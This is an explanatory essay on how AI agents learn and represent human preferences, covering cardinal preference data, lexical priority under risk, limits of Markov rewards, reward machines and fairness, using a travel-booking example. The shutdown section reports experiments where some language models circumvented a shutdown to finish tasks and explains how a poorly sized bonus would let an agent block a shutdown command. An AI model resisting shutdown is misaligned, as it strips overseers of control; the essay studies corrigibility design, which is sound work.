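Suppose Mara is choosing between two booking agents and compares the tickets each would have bought for her last four trips. Her friend Tom made the same trips. Mara and Tom agree on which ticket was better each time, and the table shows how much more each of them would have paid for the better one.

| Trip | Better ticket | Why it is better | Worth to Mara | Worth to Tom |
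|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A's | No four-hour wait at night | £60 | £3 |
| 2 | Agent A's | Window seat | £2 | £2 |
| 3 | Agent B's | Power socket | £3 | £3 |
| 4 | Agent B's | Shorter walk at the station | £4 | £4 |

Each agent wins two trips. Agent A's wins are worth £62 to Mara and agent B's are worth £7, so she clearly prefers A. Tom sleeps well on benches, so A's wins are worth only £5 to him, while B's are worth £7, and he prefers B. A program that is given only the winner of each trip gets the same data from Mara and Tom, so whichever agent it recommends will be wrong for one of them.

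Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a general version of this for training language models. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The training data consist of any number of ordinal comparisons, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They show that no algorithm using only such data can pick a most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of models that training could produce.

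The proof uses two models and two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other. Two developers agree on this but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their data are the same, so the algorithm picks the same model for both developers and fails one of them.

More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even with unlimited, error-free data. But it only shows that an algorithm must fail for some preferences and some sets of models. If one model were better on every prompt, ordinal data would be enough to find it. The theorem doesn't establish how often training involves real trade-offs, but Whitfill and Slocum give some evidence that they occur. They followed 100 examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without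 a separate reward model. The average error fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher error than they started with.

"Ordinal" here also covers only comparisons within a single case. If Mara could compare the two agents as wholes, she would still say only that she prefers A, but we could infer that avoiding the night wait and having a window seat together matter more to her than the power socket and the shorter walk. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem derives its whole cardinal scale from preferences of this kind, between gambles. The training data lack comparisons across cases, which are hard to collect for language models because a person might need weeks to decide which of two chatbots they prefer.

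### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum show that preferences satisfying the axioms always have the form

$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y),$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that model π gives response y to prompt x. They prove this by treating each prompt as a possible state of the world, which turns a choice between models into a choice between gambles. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes nothing, but multiplying the scores for that prompt alone would change how much it matters. A learner therefore needs differences in r that it can compare across prompts.

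The Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly people prefer one response to another from how often they pick each. But people would nearly always pick a response without a spelling mistake over the same response with one, and they would also nearly always pick correct medical advice over dangerous advice. The model would then treat the two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, so they don't show how often people would pick each response.

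Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five labelers to state the most they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one, and collected over 25,000 of these cardinal judgments on chatbot conversations. One of the high values was 6.34, for getting a proper answer to a question about data structures instead of the error message "#NAME?". One of the low values was 0.13, for getting the better of two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". The labelers said giving an amount took about 6–10% longer than just choosing.

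The researchers then changed DPO so that it fitted these amounts instead of the bare choices, and tested it in three ways:

- **Choosing between two models:** labelers judged responses to three prompts and then said which of two models, differing only on those prompts, they preferred overall. In 401 trials, the cardinal method favoured a model the labeler liked at least as much as the other 90% of the time, and ordinary DPO did so 83% of the time. The methods disagreed in 48 trials. The cardinal method was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, with ties counting as right for both.
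- **Training on simulated preferences:** a reward model played the part of the person. The cardinal method produced a model with 50% higher average reward. Since the simulated person reported strength perfectly, this shows what accurate reports would be worth, not whether people can give them.
- **Training on the collected judgments:** both methods ranked the preferred response first about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). When each comparison counted in proportion to its stated value, the cardinal method led by 56.7% to 52.8%. It did worse on matters of style, at 55.6% against 66.7%.

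The third test is the most realistic, and its results are modest. The lead on weighted comparisons also varied from about 4 to 28 percentage points, depending on a setting that limits how far training moves the model from its starting point.

It is still uncertain whether people can reliably report how strongly they prefer something. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed only about 67% of the time. Some of that disagreement may reflect real differences in preference, like those between Mara and Tom, so asking the same person twice would be a better test of reliability. The amounts were also hypothetical, although Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that people's stated amounts don't differ greatly from what they actually pay. The reports aren't just noise, because a model trained on them predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone.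 People can probably distinguish a £60 improvement from a £2 one, but perhaps not £3 from £4. The rough distinction is enough for Mara's choice between the two agents.

The method also assumes that people can put a price on every improvement. If the agent asks Mara how much she would pay to keep her promise to her sister, she may refuse to name an amount, because she wouldn't break the promise no matter how much money it saved her.

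### Lexical priority

Smith, in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, calls one moral requirement *lexically prior* to another if we must uphold the first however many times this means violating the second. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and look at the second only to break ties. If x measures the prior consideration and y the lesser one, then

$$(x, y) \succ (x', y') \iff x > x', \text{ or } x = x' \text{ and } y > y'.$$

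Mara ranks tickets first by whether they let her keep her promise, and considers price and emissions only to break ties. With three tickets, a 1,000-point penalty for missing the opening was enough to produce the right order. Some utility function can always reproduce a lexical order over finitely many options, but this can fail when the first consideration varies continuously. Let x be the probability that Mara arrives on time and y the number of pounds she saves, and suppose that any increase in x outweighs any saving.

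Suppose that a utility function u represents this order. For each x, saving £1 is better than saving nothing, so u(x, 1) is greater than u(x, 0). Between any two different real numbers there is a fraction, so pick one between these two and call it q(x). Now take a higher probability x′. Since x′ with no saving is better than x with a saving of £1,

$$q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x', 0) < q(x').$$

Every probability between 0 and 1 therefore has a different fraction. But all fractions can be listed one after another, and no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are too few fractions to give each probability its own, so u can't exist.

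This rules out any numerical score, not just one based on expected value. The proof would not cover an agent that rounded probabilities to whole percentage points and capped savings, because a score with a large enough weight on the promise could then represent its preferences. But expected utility fails even with three outcomes. In A, Mara is on time and saves £50. In B, she is on time and saves nothing. In C, she misses the opening. B lies between A and C, so the continuity axiom requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Any mixture with a chance of C is worse than B because it puts the promise at risk, and a mixture with no chance of C is just A, which is better than B. Continuity therefore fails, while the other three axioms can still hold.

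If breaking a promise carries an infinite penalty, an agent can't rank options that each carry some risk of breaking it. Smith's example is a doctor with three drugs that cure a fatal disease but have a 20%, a 1% and a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If death counts as minus infinity, all three drugs have an expected utility of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to avoid the first. The better solution is to give each outcome a list of utilities, average each position in the list separately, and compare the averages in order, using later positions only to break ties. If death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1), the drugs score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and the third is best.

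### An instruction to stop

Benavoli and colleagues use such lists to make a person's instruction to stop outrank an agent's task. In their model, the agent chooses what to do about the task, x, and whether to end up off (a = 1) or on (a = 0). The person's command is a\*, which is 1 for "shut down" and 0 otherwise. The agent should never block a shutdown that the person wants or cause one that she doesn't. Its preferences about the task should not depend on whether it is on or off, and its preference between being on and off should not depend on what it does about the task.

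The last condition makes the utility additive, with one term for a and another for x. No fixed term for a can do the job. To make the agent obey a shutdown command whatever the task, being off must be worth more than being on by at least the largest possible difference in task value. To stop it from switching itself off without a command, being on must be worth more by the same margin. The bonus therefore has to depend on the command:

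$$\nu([a, x] \mid a^*) = \begin{cases} \nu_2(x) + \gamma & \text{if } a = a^* \\ \nu_2(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Learning this from examples is risky. If the data don't record whether the person had given the command, the agent learns to prefer whichever state people preferred more often, and may try to bring that state about.

Even when the designers write the bonus in by hand, they have to choose its size, γ. Suppose one task is worth at most 10 points and γ is 25. The agent will obey a command to stop during a single task, but it will block the command if that lets it complete three 10-point tasks, because it gains 30 points and loses 25. In 2025 experiments that Benavoli and colleagues cite, language models worked through a series of tasks after a warning that they would be shut down partway. Some, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish.

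A larger γ only raises the number of tasks needed to outweigh the command, and an infinite γ makes all obedient actions equally good, so the agent cannot choose between better and worse ways of doing its work. Benavoli and colleagues instead use a two-layer list, which records first whether the agent's state matches the command and then the value of the task. The agent compares task values only between actions that tie on the first layer, so no number of tasks can outweigh the command.

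They conclude that agents need lexicographic utilities to be both useful and safe to shut down. This holds only if the tasks' total value has no limit. With at most three tasks worth 10 points each, a γ of 31 would be enough. They leave building such a utility into a real system to future work.

### The objection from risk

Suppose that Mara's fast flight has a 3% chance of making her late and the train has a 2.9% chance. If any difference in the probability of keeping her promise outranks money, the agent must choose the train over the flight even if the train costs £5,000. It would then be ranking two tickets that Mara can't rank, because of a difference she might not care about. It would also have to prefer having her travel the day before and stay in a hotel, since that makes her even less likely to be late. Price and emissions would count only between options with exactly the same chance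 of getting her there on time, which almost never happens.

Mara said that no saving would make her break her promise, but that doesn't settle how much a small risk of breaking it matters. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every way of extending lexical priority to such risks goes wrong. If any risk is too much, hardly any action is acceptable, because almost anything could break some promise, perhaps a forgotten one. If the priority applies only when an action is certain to break a promise, it almost never applies. For example, even the late flight might get Mara there for the opening if the recital started late enough.

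### Thresholds and constraints

The remaining option is a threshold. Suppose the agent may accept a risk of up to 5% for a large enough saving, but no higher risk. A cheaper connection adds a 4% risk of missing the opening, and a cheaper airport bus adds a separate 4%. Each is acceptable alone, but together they create a risk of 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, which is above the threshold.

Applying the threshold to the whole trip doesn't solve the problem, because risk also accumulates across trips. If Mara makes one promise per trip and each has a 1% chance of being broken, the chance of breaking at least one passes 5% on the sixth trip. An agent that applied one threshold to all her trips together would have to refuse a ticket on the sixth trip that it accepted on the first, and a newly installed agent could accept it again. Huemer makes the same point about juries, whose standard of proof would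 depend on how many risky verdicts they had already given.

A separate threshold for each promise avoids this but has odd results too. With a limit of 10%, the agent could adopt a plan certain to break one of ten promises, picked at random, but not a plan with a 10.1% chance of breaking one promise and no risk to the others. This adapts an example in which Huemer applies a limit to each person's risk of having their rights violated.

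Some philosophers would have the agent ignore very small risks, a strategy that *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) calls discounting. Smith shows that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. If ten of ten million pills are poisoned, the chance of taking a poisoned one is one in a million, so an agent that ignores only risks below one in five million would take it into account. But if each pill counts as a separate outcome, the chance of taking any particular poisoned pill is one in ten million, so the agent ignores all ten. It would ignore the harmless pills for the same reason and have no outcomes left to evaluate. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) proposes a threshold relative to the most likely outcome. According to Smith, this keeps the agent from ignoring every outcome but still gives different answers for different divisions.

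Smith's own proposal is to ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, meaning that they would need a lot of explaining if they happened. A fatal crash on a short drive by a sober driver in a working car would need explaining, but drawing a poisoned pill from the pile would not. Dividing the outcomes more finely doesn't change whether they need explaining, so the proposal solves the problem of division. It wouldn't help Mara much, though, because an ordinary flight delay needs little explaining. Her agent couldn't ignore the risk of a delay, so avoiding that risk would still outrank any saving.

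Engineers more often treat the higher priority as a constraint, which is simple and lets lower-priority values affect the choice. *SPA* (2025), a method for training language models to put one aim before another, sets an optimal or acceptable level for the first aim, such as harmlessness, and pursues the second, such as helpfulness, within that limit. If Mara's agent requires at least a 95% chance of arriving on time, it can then compare the qualifying tickets on price and emissions to find the best one.

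But a constraint gives the agent no reason to do better than the minimum. The agent would choose a £139 ticket with a 95.1% chance of being on time over an otherwise identical £140 ticket with a 99.5% chance, though Mara would surely pay the extra pound. A rail strike may also leave no ticket that meets the requirement, and the constraint then gives the agent no guidance.

### Very large finite weights

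Huemer prefers to give up infinite priority altogether. If breaking a promise has a large but finite weight W, then a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. With W at £10,000, each percentage point of risk counts as a loss of £100. The 0.1-point difference between the fast flight and the train counts as a loss of £10, which matters but doesn't outweigh every other consideration. The weights add up sensibly across decisions, and dividing the outcomes more finely changes nothing.

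However, a saving of more than £10,000 would now justify breaking the promise, which Mara denies. A very large W, such as £1,000,000, raises that threshold but brings back the objection from risk. An error of just 0.01 percentage points in the agent's estimate of the risk would then be worth £100, the largest price difference on her original menu.

One way to make a finite weight safe is to limit how large the lower-priority scores can get. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes an agent with separate scores for deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing its task. The task score has a limit, and the weights are far enough apart that each safety score outweighs those below it. The paper proves that the chance of violating any safety criterion stays within a bound even if the agent has learned the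 scores with some error.

The same idea could work for Mara. Suppose that her first £100 of savings is worth half a point, the next £100 a quarter, and so on, so that all possible savings together are worth less than one point:

$$v(s) = 1 - 2^{-s/100}.$$

If breaking the promise subtracts 20 points, no saving can make up for it. A risk p is worth taking only if v(s) is greater than 20p, so the agent needs to save about £32 to accept a 1% risk and about £232 to accept a 4% risk, and it will never accept a 5% risk. This is an ordinary expected utility that satisfies continuity, and it limits risk without a sudden jump.

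Smith's main criticism is that this approach makes one person's headache matter less than another's when the harms fall on different people. That isn't a problem when all the pounds are Mara's, but the approach still fails over many trips. If the agent counts her savings across all trips, then once it has saved her £700, everything it could save in future is worth less than a 0.04% risk of breaking a promise, so money again counts for almost nothing. If it starts from zero on each trip, the risks it accepts add up without limit.

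Strict priority works better when the agent can check directly whether an option meets the condition. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a strict rule against killing might stop a robot from ever driving a car, since any drive could cause a death. They think an instruction to shut down is easier to handle because it is clear and engineers can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. The agent can usually tell whether it is obeying, so most of its options tie on obedience, which comes first, and it chooses between them by their value for the task.

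Part of Mara's promise works this way, in that the agent can strictly refuse any ticket due to arrive after the recital starts, because it can read the arrival time off the timetable. This excludes the late flight at any price. The rule isn't enough, since a train due five minutes before the opening would pass even if it usually ran late. The agent also needs a finite weight on the risk of delay. Unlike a price for breaking her promise, Mara can reasonably give this weight, for example by saying how much she would pay to take an earlier train.

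## Preferences about whole courses of action and patterns of decisions

Some preferences are about more than a single step. Mara would happily take the £40 flight and miss the opening if she hadn't made her sister a promise weeks earlier, so an agent that sees only the late arrival can't tell whether it matters. Other preferences concern several decisions at once. She might want to fly one way and take the train the other, or want the agent to share out her spare concert tickets fairly.

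The usual objective in reinforcement learning, a Markov reward, is a sum of scores for single steps, with later scores multiplied by a discount factor γ. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that maximising such a sum can express everything we mean by goals and purposes.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

To test the hypothesis, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, defined a task in three ways:

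- **A set of acceptable policies:** every policy in the set must score higher than every policy outside it. In a stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie.
- **An ordering of policies:** some are great, some good and some bad, and the ordering may leave others unranked.
- **An ordering of trajectories:** a trajectory is a sequence of states and actions of fixed length. One such task is to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

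For each kind of task, they found cases that no Markov reward can express. In one small example that works for all three, two states offer the same two actions, and the agent should choose a different action in each state. Mara's wish to fly one way and take the train the other has this form, if she doesn't mind which way she flies.

She makes both journeys whatever the agent books, so its choices don't affect which journeys come up. Write FT for flying out and taking the train back, and similarly for the other plans. If the rewards are $r_1$ for the outward journey and $r_2$ for the return, then

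$$V(FT) + V(TF) = r_1(F) + r_1(T) + \gamma\,[r_2(F) + r_2(T)] = V(FF) + V(TT).$$

The values of the two plans she likes, FT and TF, add up to the same total as those of the two she doesn't, FF and TT, so no reward can rank both plans she likes above the other two. A reward that places FT above FF and TT must place TF below them. Abel and colleagues prove that changing the discount factor, or how actions lead from state to state, doesn't help.

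They also mention a robot that should always move in the same direction on a grid. Any of the four directions will do, as long as the robot never switches. Again, no Markov reward makes exactly these four policies best. A person has this kind of preference if they want an agent to treat like cases alike and care less about which treatment it picks.

A designer can test whether a reward exists for a given task and environment. For each policy, a program calculates how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. The policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality. Linear programming then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin, or shows that no such rewards exist. If the task is a set of acceptable policies,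 the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

This takes time polynomial in the length of the task description, but the description can be very long. With three actions, there are 81 deterministic policies for four states and about 3.5 billion for twenty, which is too many for anyone to write out a complete ordering. The problem becomes NP-hard if the rewards must come from a fixed finite list.

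Abel and colleagues ran the test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and failures were more common when the acceptable policies differed more from each other. Because the sets were random, the results are weak evidence of how often real people's preferences fail the test. The example with two journeys is more worrying, because people want variety and consistency.

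### What a person must accept for step rewards to suffice

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* which preferences a Markov reward can express. They start from a person's preferences over *histories*, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. They then define her as preferring one policy to another if, from some point on, she always prefers the lottery over histories that the first policy produces. Abel and Ho (2026) call this a natural way to connect preferences over histories with preferences over policies in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, but only one choice among several.

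If her preferences over these lotteries satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, they can be represented by a utility function u on histories. A designer can then reward each new step with the resulting change in u, so that the rewards sum to the history's utility, up to a constant. But each reward may depend on the entire preceding history, so the rewards need not be Markov.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Write t·A for a step t followed by the future A. For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B,

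$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A,$$

where ∼ means indifference. If γ(t) is 1, these are even chances, and the person doesn't care which of the two futures the step t comes before.

The familiar sum of rewards follows in a few lines. Let A be any history h, and let B be the empty history, whose utility we can set to 0. Write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

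$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

So the value of a history is the reward for its first step plus the discounted value of the rest. A Markov reward with this kind of discount exists if and only if the person's preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Comparing two futures after the same first step shows what the fifth axiom asks of her:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)].$$

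An earlier step can shrink or remove the difference between two futures, but can't reverse it. She therefore has to accept that the past never makes the worse of two futures the better one. This is often reasonable. For example, a cold sandwich on the outbound trip is no reason to prefer a slower train home.

The equation does not hold for promises. Mara can arrive on time for £90 (A) or late for £40 (B). She prefers A if she has promised to attend and B if she has promised nothing, so u(A) − u(B) would have to be positive in one case and negative in the other. The equation also fails to represent her wish to fly only one way, since she prefers to return by train if she flew out and to fly back if she took the train out.

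Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so a person who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either. But Mara could reasonably object to an agent that books the right flight but would have broken her promise to save her £1,001, even if breaking it would never save nearly that much. If she objects because fares might one day differ by that amount, though, the state is reachable, and a preference over histories covers her concern.

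### Adding memory

The designer can repair the promise case by adding to the state a record of whether Mara has an open promise. Arriving late with an open promise is then a different step from arriving late without one, so the reward can differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) has a similar example, in which a robot should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The paper's algorithms use sequences of events that earned a reward to learn what to remember.

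A *reward machine* keeps the record in a separate device with a finite number of states. Events move the machine from one state to another, and each move can carry a reward. This one handles Mara's promise:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Mara promises to attend | Open promise | 0 |
| No promise | The recital opens without her | No promise | 0 |
| Open promise | Her sister releases her | No promise | 0 |
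| Open promise | She is seated for the opening | No promise | 0 |
| Open promise | The recital opens without her | No promise | −1,000 |

Suppose the agent also subtracts the price of each ticket and ignores emissions. While the promise is open, the £90 flight scores −90 and the late one scores −1,040. If her sister phones to release her from it, the late flight scores −40 and becomes the better choice. The agent with a fixed penalty for lateness got this case wrong.

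The reward is Markov again once the state includes the machine's state, so standard learning algorithms still work. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), these machines can express any reward that depends on the past only through a finite number of patterns that regular expressions can describe. They can't count without limit. If Mara felt she owed her sister one visit for every visit she had received, a machine could track how many visits she owed only up to some maximum, though a maximum of fifty would be enough for a family.

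Someone still has to build the reward machine. *RM-VLM* (2026) derives reward machines from task descriptions in ordinary language, and the algorithm in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) can learn one from preferences between sequences of events. The number of states also grows quickly as the machine tracks more things. A machine that tracks ten separate promises, each open or not, needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states.

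Linear temporal logic can state the promise in one line:

$$\Box\,\big(\text{promise} \rightarrow (\neg\,\text{opening}\;\;\mathcal{U}\;\;(\text{seated} \lor \text{released}))\big).$$

The box means "always" and $\mathcal{U}$ means "until", so the formula requires that whenever Mara makes a promise, the opening must not happen until she is seated or her sister has released her. The formula is easier to read and check than a table of transitions. But like a goal, it can't rank two tickets that would both get Mara there on time, so the agent would still need a score to choose among the tickets the formula allows.

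### Several objectives, risk and what could have happened

A record of the past doesn't solve every problem with Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) study three other kinds of task in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. For each, they require a reward to reproduce the whole ordering of policies, not just the best one, because a Markov reward can always make any single deterministic policy optimal.

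Their first result is about agents with several rewards, such as one for punctuality and one for price. A single Markov reward can replace them only if the agent ranks policies as some weighted sum of them would. Except in trivial cases, this rules out lexical priority, maximising the lowest total, and maximising one total subject to a minimum for another. The large weight that worked for Mara's three tickets fails here because policies can randomise between actions, so the totals vary continuously. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) shows that if a person's preferences satisfy the other axioms, with a fixed discount, but not continuity, each step earns a list of rewards and the agent compares their totals in order of priority.

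Bowling and colleagues object to minimum requirements on expected totals for a different reason. Suppose the agent must keep Mara's overall risk of being late to 5%, and snow and clear weather are equally likely. It may plan to take a ticket with a 10% risk if it snows and one with no risk if it doesn't, because the average is 5%. But once it is snowing, the 10% ticket breaks the limit, so whether the ticket is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done in clear weather. They think this is much harder to defend than giving up independence in general.

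The second kind of task involves attitudes to risk, such as preferring a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 points or nothing. A curved utility scale can represent this preference, but Skalse and Abate prove that Markov rewards can't reproduce the curve if the discount factor is fixed and at least 0.5. This is because if two such rewards order all infinite courses of events in the same way, their totals can differ only in their zero point and unit of measurement.

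The result depends on the fixed discount. Take the earlier scale for Mara's savings, $v(s) = 1 - 2^{-s/100}$. If one trip saves s pounds and later trips save s′, then

$$v(s + s') = v(s) + 2^{-s/100}\,v(s').$$

This has the form of Bowling and colleagues' equation, with a reward of v(s) and a discount that depends on how much the trip saved. Saving £100 twice gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is v(200). Most other curves don't split up like this, but the agent can handle them by storing a running total and rewarding each step by the change in utility. Abel and Ho describe recent work that uses a running total for goals such as keeping a sum within a range, which would suit a travel budget.

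Skalse and Abate call the third kind *modal* tasks, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is an instruction to always remain able to return to the starting state. The agent doesn't have to return, so a record of its movements can't show whether it obeyed. In any one environment, an ordinary reward can express this task by penalising every state from which the agent can't get back. But no single reward can express a modal task in every environment, unless what the agent could do makes no real difference to the task.

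Mara might tell her agent to send her only to places from which she could still get home that night. An agent that can look up the timetable would do better with this instruction than with penalties for a list of stations that have no late train, because the list would be wrong as soon as the timetable changed. Computation tree logic can express the instruction because it can also describe what could happen, while linear temporal logic can describe only what does happen.

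### Fairness across cases

Suppose Mara has a spare ticket for each of two concerts and asks the agent to give each one to her cousin Ana or her friend Ben. She cares most about treating Ana and Ben equally, and a little about favouring family. The agent asks her who should get the ticket for the first concert and who should get the ticket for the second.

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) explain why this may not work. They study *decision rules*, which give an answer for every case that could come up, such as who should receive each available kidney. In their model, one person has several *priorities*, each with its own ranking of all the rules. Each priority j has a utility function $u_j$ and a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights sum to 1. The model keeps the priorities separate because the person may regard each as authoritative and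 be unable to settle every conflict between them.

Here are the four possible rules for Mara's tickets, with a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family:

| Rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tickets to Ana | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| First to Ana, second to Ben | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| First to Ben, second to Ana | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both tickets to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is the two-journeys problem again, with people in place of vehicles. No score that treats the tickets separately can rank both equal splits above both unequal ones.

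The agent makes this problem worse by asking for *local comparisons*, in which a person judges which of two answers is better in a single case without being told what the rule does elsewhere. Equality favours giving the first ticket to Ana by one point if Ben gets the second, and to Ben by one point if Ana gets the second. Flanigan and Si call such a priority *perfectly inseparable*, meaning that it favours one answer by some amount δ under half of the possible rules for the other cases, and the other answer by δ under the other half.

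To answer a local comparison between y and y′, the person has to combine these verdicts. For each priority, let $d_j(y, y')$ be the combined strength of the case for y over y′. The total evidence on each side is then

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max\{d_j(y,y'),\,0\}, \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max\{d_j(y',y),\,0\}.$$

The proof's only assumption about how she combines the verdicts is that she treats all background rules alike. A perfectly inseparable priority produces the same collection of numbers for y over y′ as for y′ over y, half of them δ and half −δ, so it adds the same amount to $s^+$ and $s^-$. This amount cancels out if her answers depend only on the difference between $s^+$ and $s^-$, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

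Mara's answers lean towards Ana for both concerts because only the family priority is left. Removing equality from the model would change only how noisy her answers seem. A standard learner would give both tickets to Ana, for a total of 0.10 when 0.95 was available. Neither more questions of the same kind nor a better learning algorithm would help, because even unlimited answers would be consistent with any weight on equality from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

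Less symmetrical priorities do affect the average preference for each ticket, but a learner may misread the effect. Suppose Mara wants Ana to have 55% of the two tickets and Ben 45%, and scores each division by the negative sum of the squared differences from these shares. Splitting the tickets scores −0.005, giving both to Ana −0.405 and giving both to Ben −0.605. If Ben gets the second ticket, giving the first to Ana rather than Ben improves the score by 0.6. If Ana gets the second, giving the first to Ben rather than Ana improves it by 0.4. Averaged over these two cases, Mara prefers to give the first ticket to Ana, and the same is true of the second. A learner that treats the tickets separately concludes that Ana should have both, although Mara wanted something close to an even split.

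These results depend on asking about each case in isolation. Asking Mara "Ben is getting the second ticket, so who should get the first?" would immediately reveal her concern for equality. If tickets come up one after another, the agent can store who got the last one, just as it stored her promise. Relying on stored records is harder for rules that must cover many cases in advance. Flanigan and Si's examples include a rule that should treat two patients alike if they differ only in belonging to a protected group. The second patient may never appear, so the agent may have no record to consult.

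### Forced answers and reported indecision

Priorities can also conflict within a single case. Flanigan and Si call a person *indifferent* if there is little evidence on either side, which doesn't require an exact tie, and *conflicted* if there is plenty on both sides but neither is far enough ahead. Suppose she needs a lead of at least a quarter of the total evidence. If there is 0.6 on one side and 0.1 on the other, she can decide. If there is 0.4 and 0.3, she is conflicted, because the lead is 0.1 and she needs 0.175. Bradley–Terry and similar models are the special case in which she needs no minimum evidence or lead and applies every priority to each case independently of the rest.

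When a question allows only two answers, a conflicted or indifferent person has to pick one somehow. To test how this affects a learner, Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, each relevant to one priority. They set both thresholds at 0.25 and repeated the simulation for 40 random sets of weights. The learner assumed that answers followed the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows how much utility the learned rule lost, as a share of the available range.

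| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the weightiest priority that can decide | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

For most decisions, then, forced answers did little harm. The errors in the weights were larger, at 14–24% of the maximum possible. In 38 of 40 runs, people who followed their highest-weighted priority made it seem more important than it was. An agent that cited these weights to justify a choice would exaggerate how much that priority matters, even if the choice was good.

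Letting people report indecision avoided this distortion and sped up learning. In these simulations, the learner chose its own questions and knew how people answered them. Flanigan and Si measured the error in the weights on a scale from 0 to 2. With both thresholds at 0.4, a learner that used reports of indecision had an error below 0.05 after about 25 questions and 0.014 after 100. A learner that received only forced answers had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A learner that threw away the undecided answers had an error of 0.34.

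The gain comes from the information in the answer "I can't decide." It means the evidence lies within a band around an even balance, which limits the weights from both sides, whereas picking Ana shows only that the evidence for her is far enough ahead. Asking people to distinguish conflict from indifference barely changed the speed of learning, but an agent that has to explain its choices still needs the distinction.

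The advantage disappeared when the thresholds were so high that the simulated people were undecided about nearly everything. They also reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, while real people might say they are undecided to avoid thinking. The experiments with gambles and headsets showed that how often people decline to rank options varies a lot with the task.

### Asking for the priorities themselves

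Since local comparisons can miss a priority, Flanigan and Si propose *priority-aware learning*, which asks for priorities directly. The learner first asks the person to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave, and turns each description into a utility function over rules. It then asks for comparisons, and for the reasons behind some of the answers. If a reason reveals a new priority, the learner adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers. Once the learner knows the priorities, each answer puts a linear constraint on their weights, so it can choose questions that quickly narrow the range of possible weights.

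This would suit an agent that has to justify its choices. Mara can say "share them out equally" in one sentence, but questions about single concerts would never reveal that preference. The agent could later give equality as its reason, and she would recognise it as hers.

The proposal is untested, and translating words into functions could easily go wrong. For example, "equally" might mean the same number of tickets, tickets of the same value, or more tickets for whoever has been to fewer concerts. Flanigan and Si suggest that the learner stay uncertain between such readings and ask which is meant if the difference would affect a decision. They also doubt that people have exact utilities for every possible rule, and think a rough version of the right priorities may be more faithful than a precise score that leaves them out.

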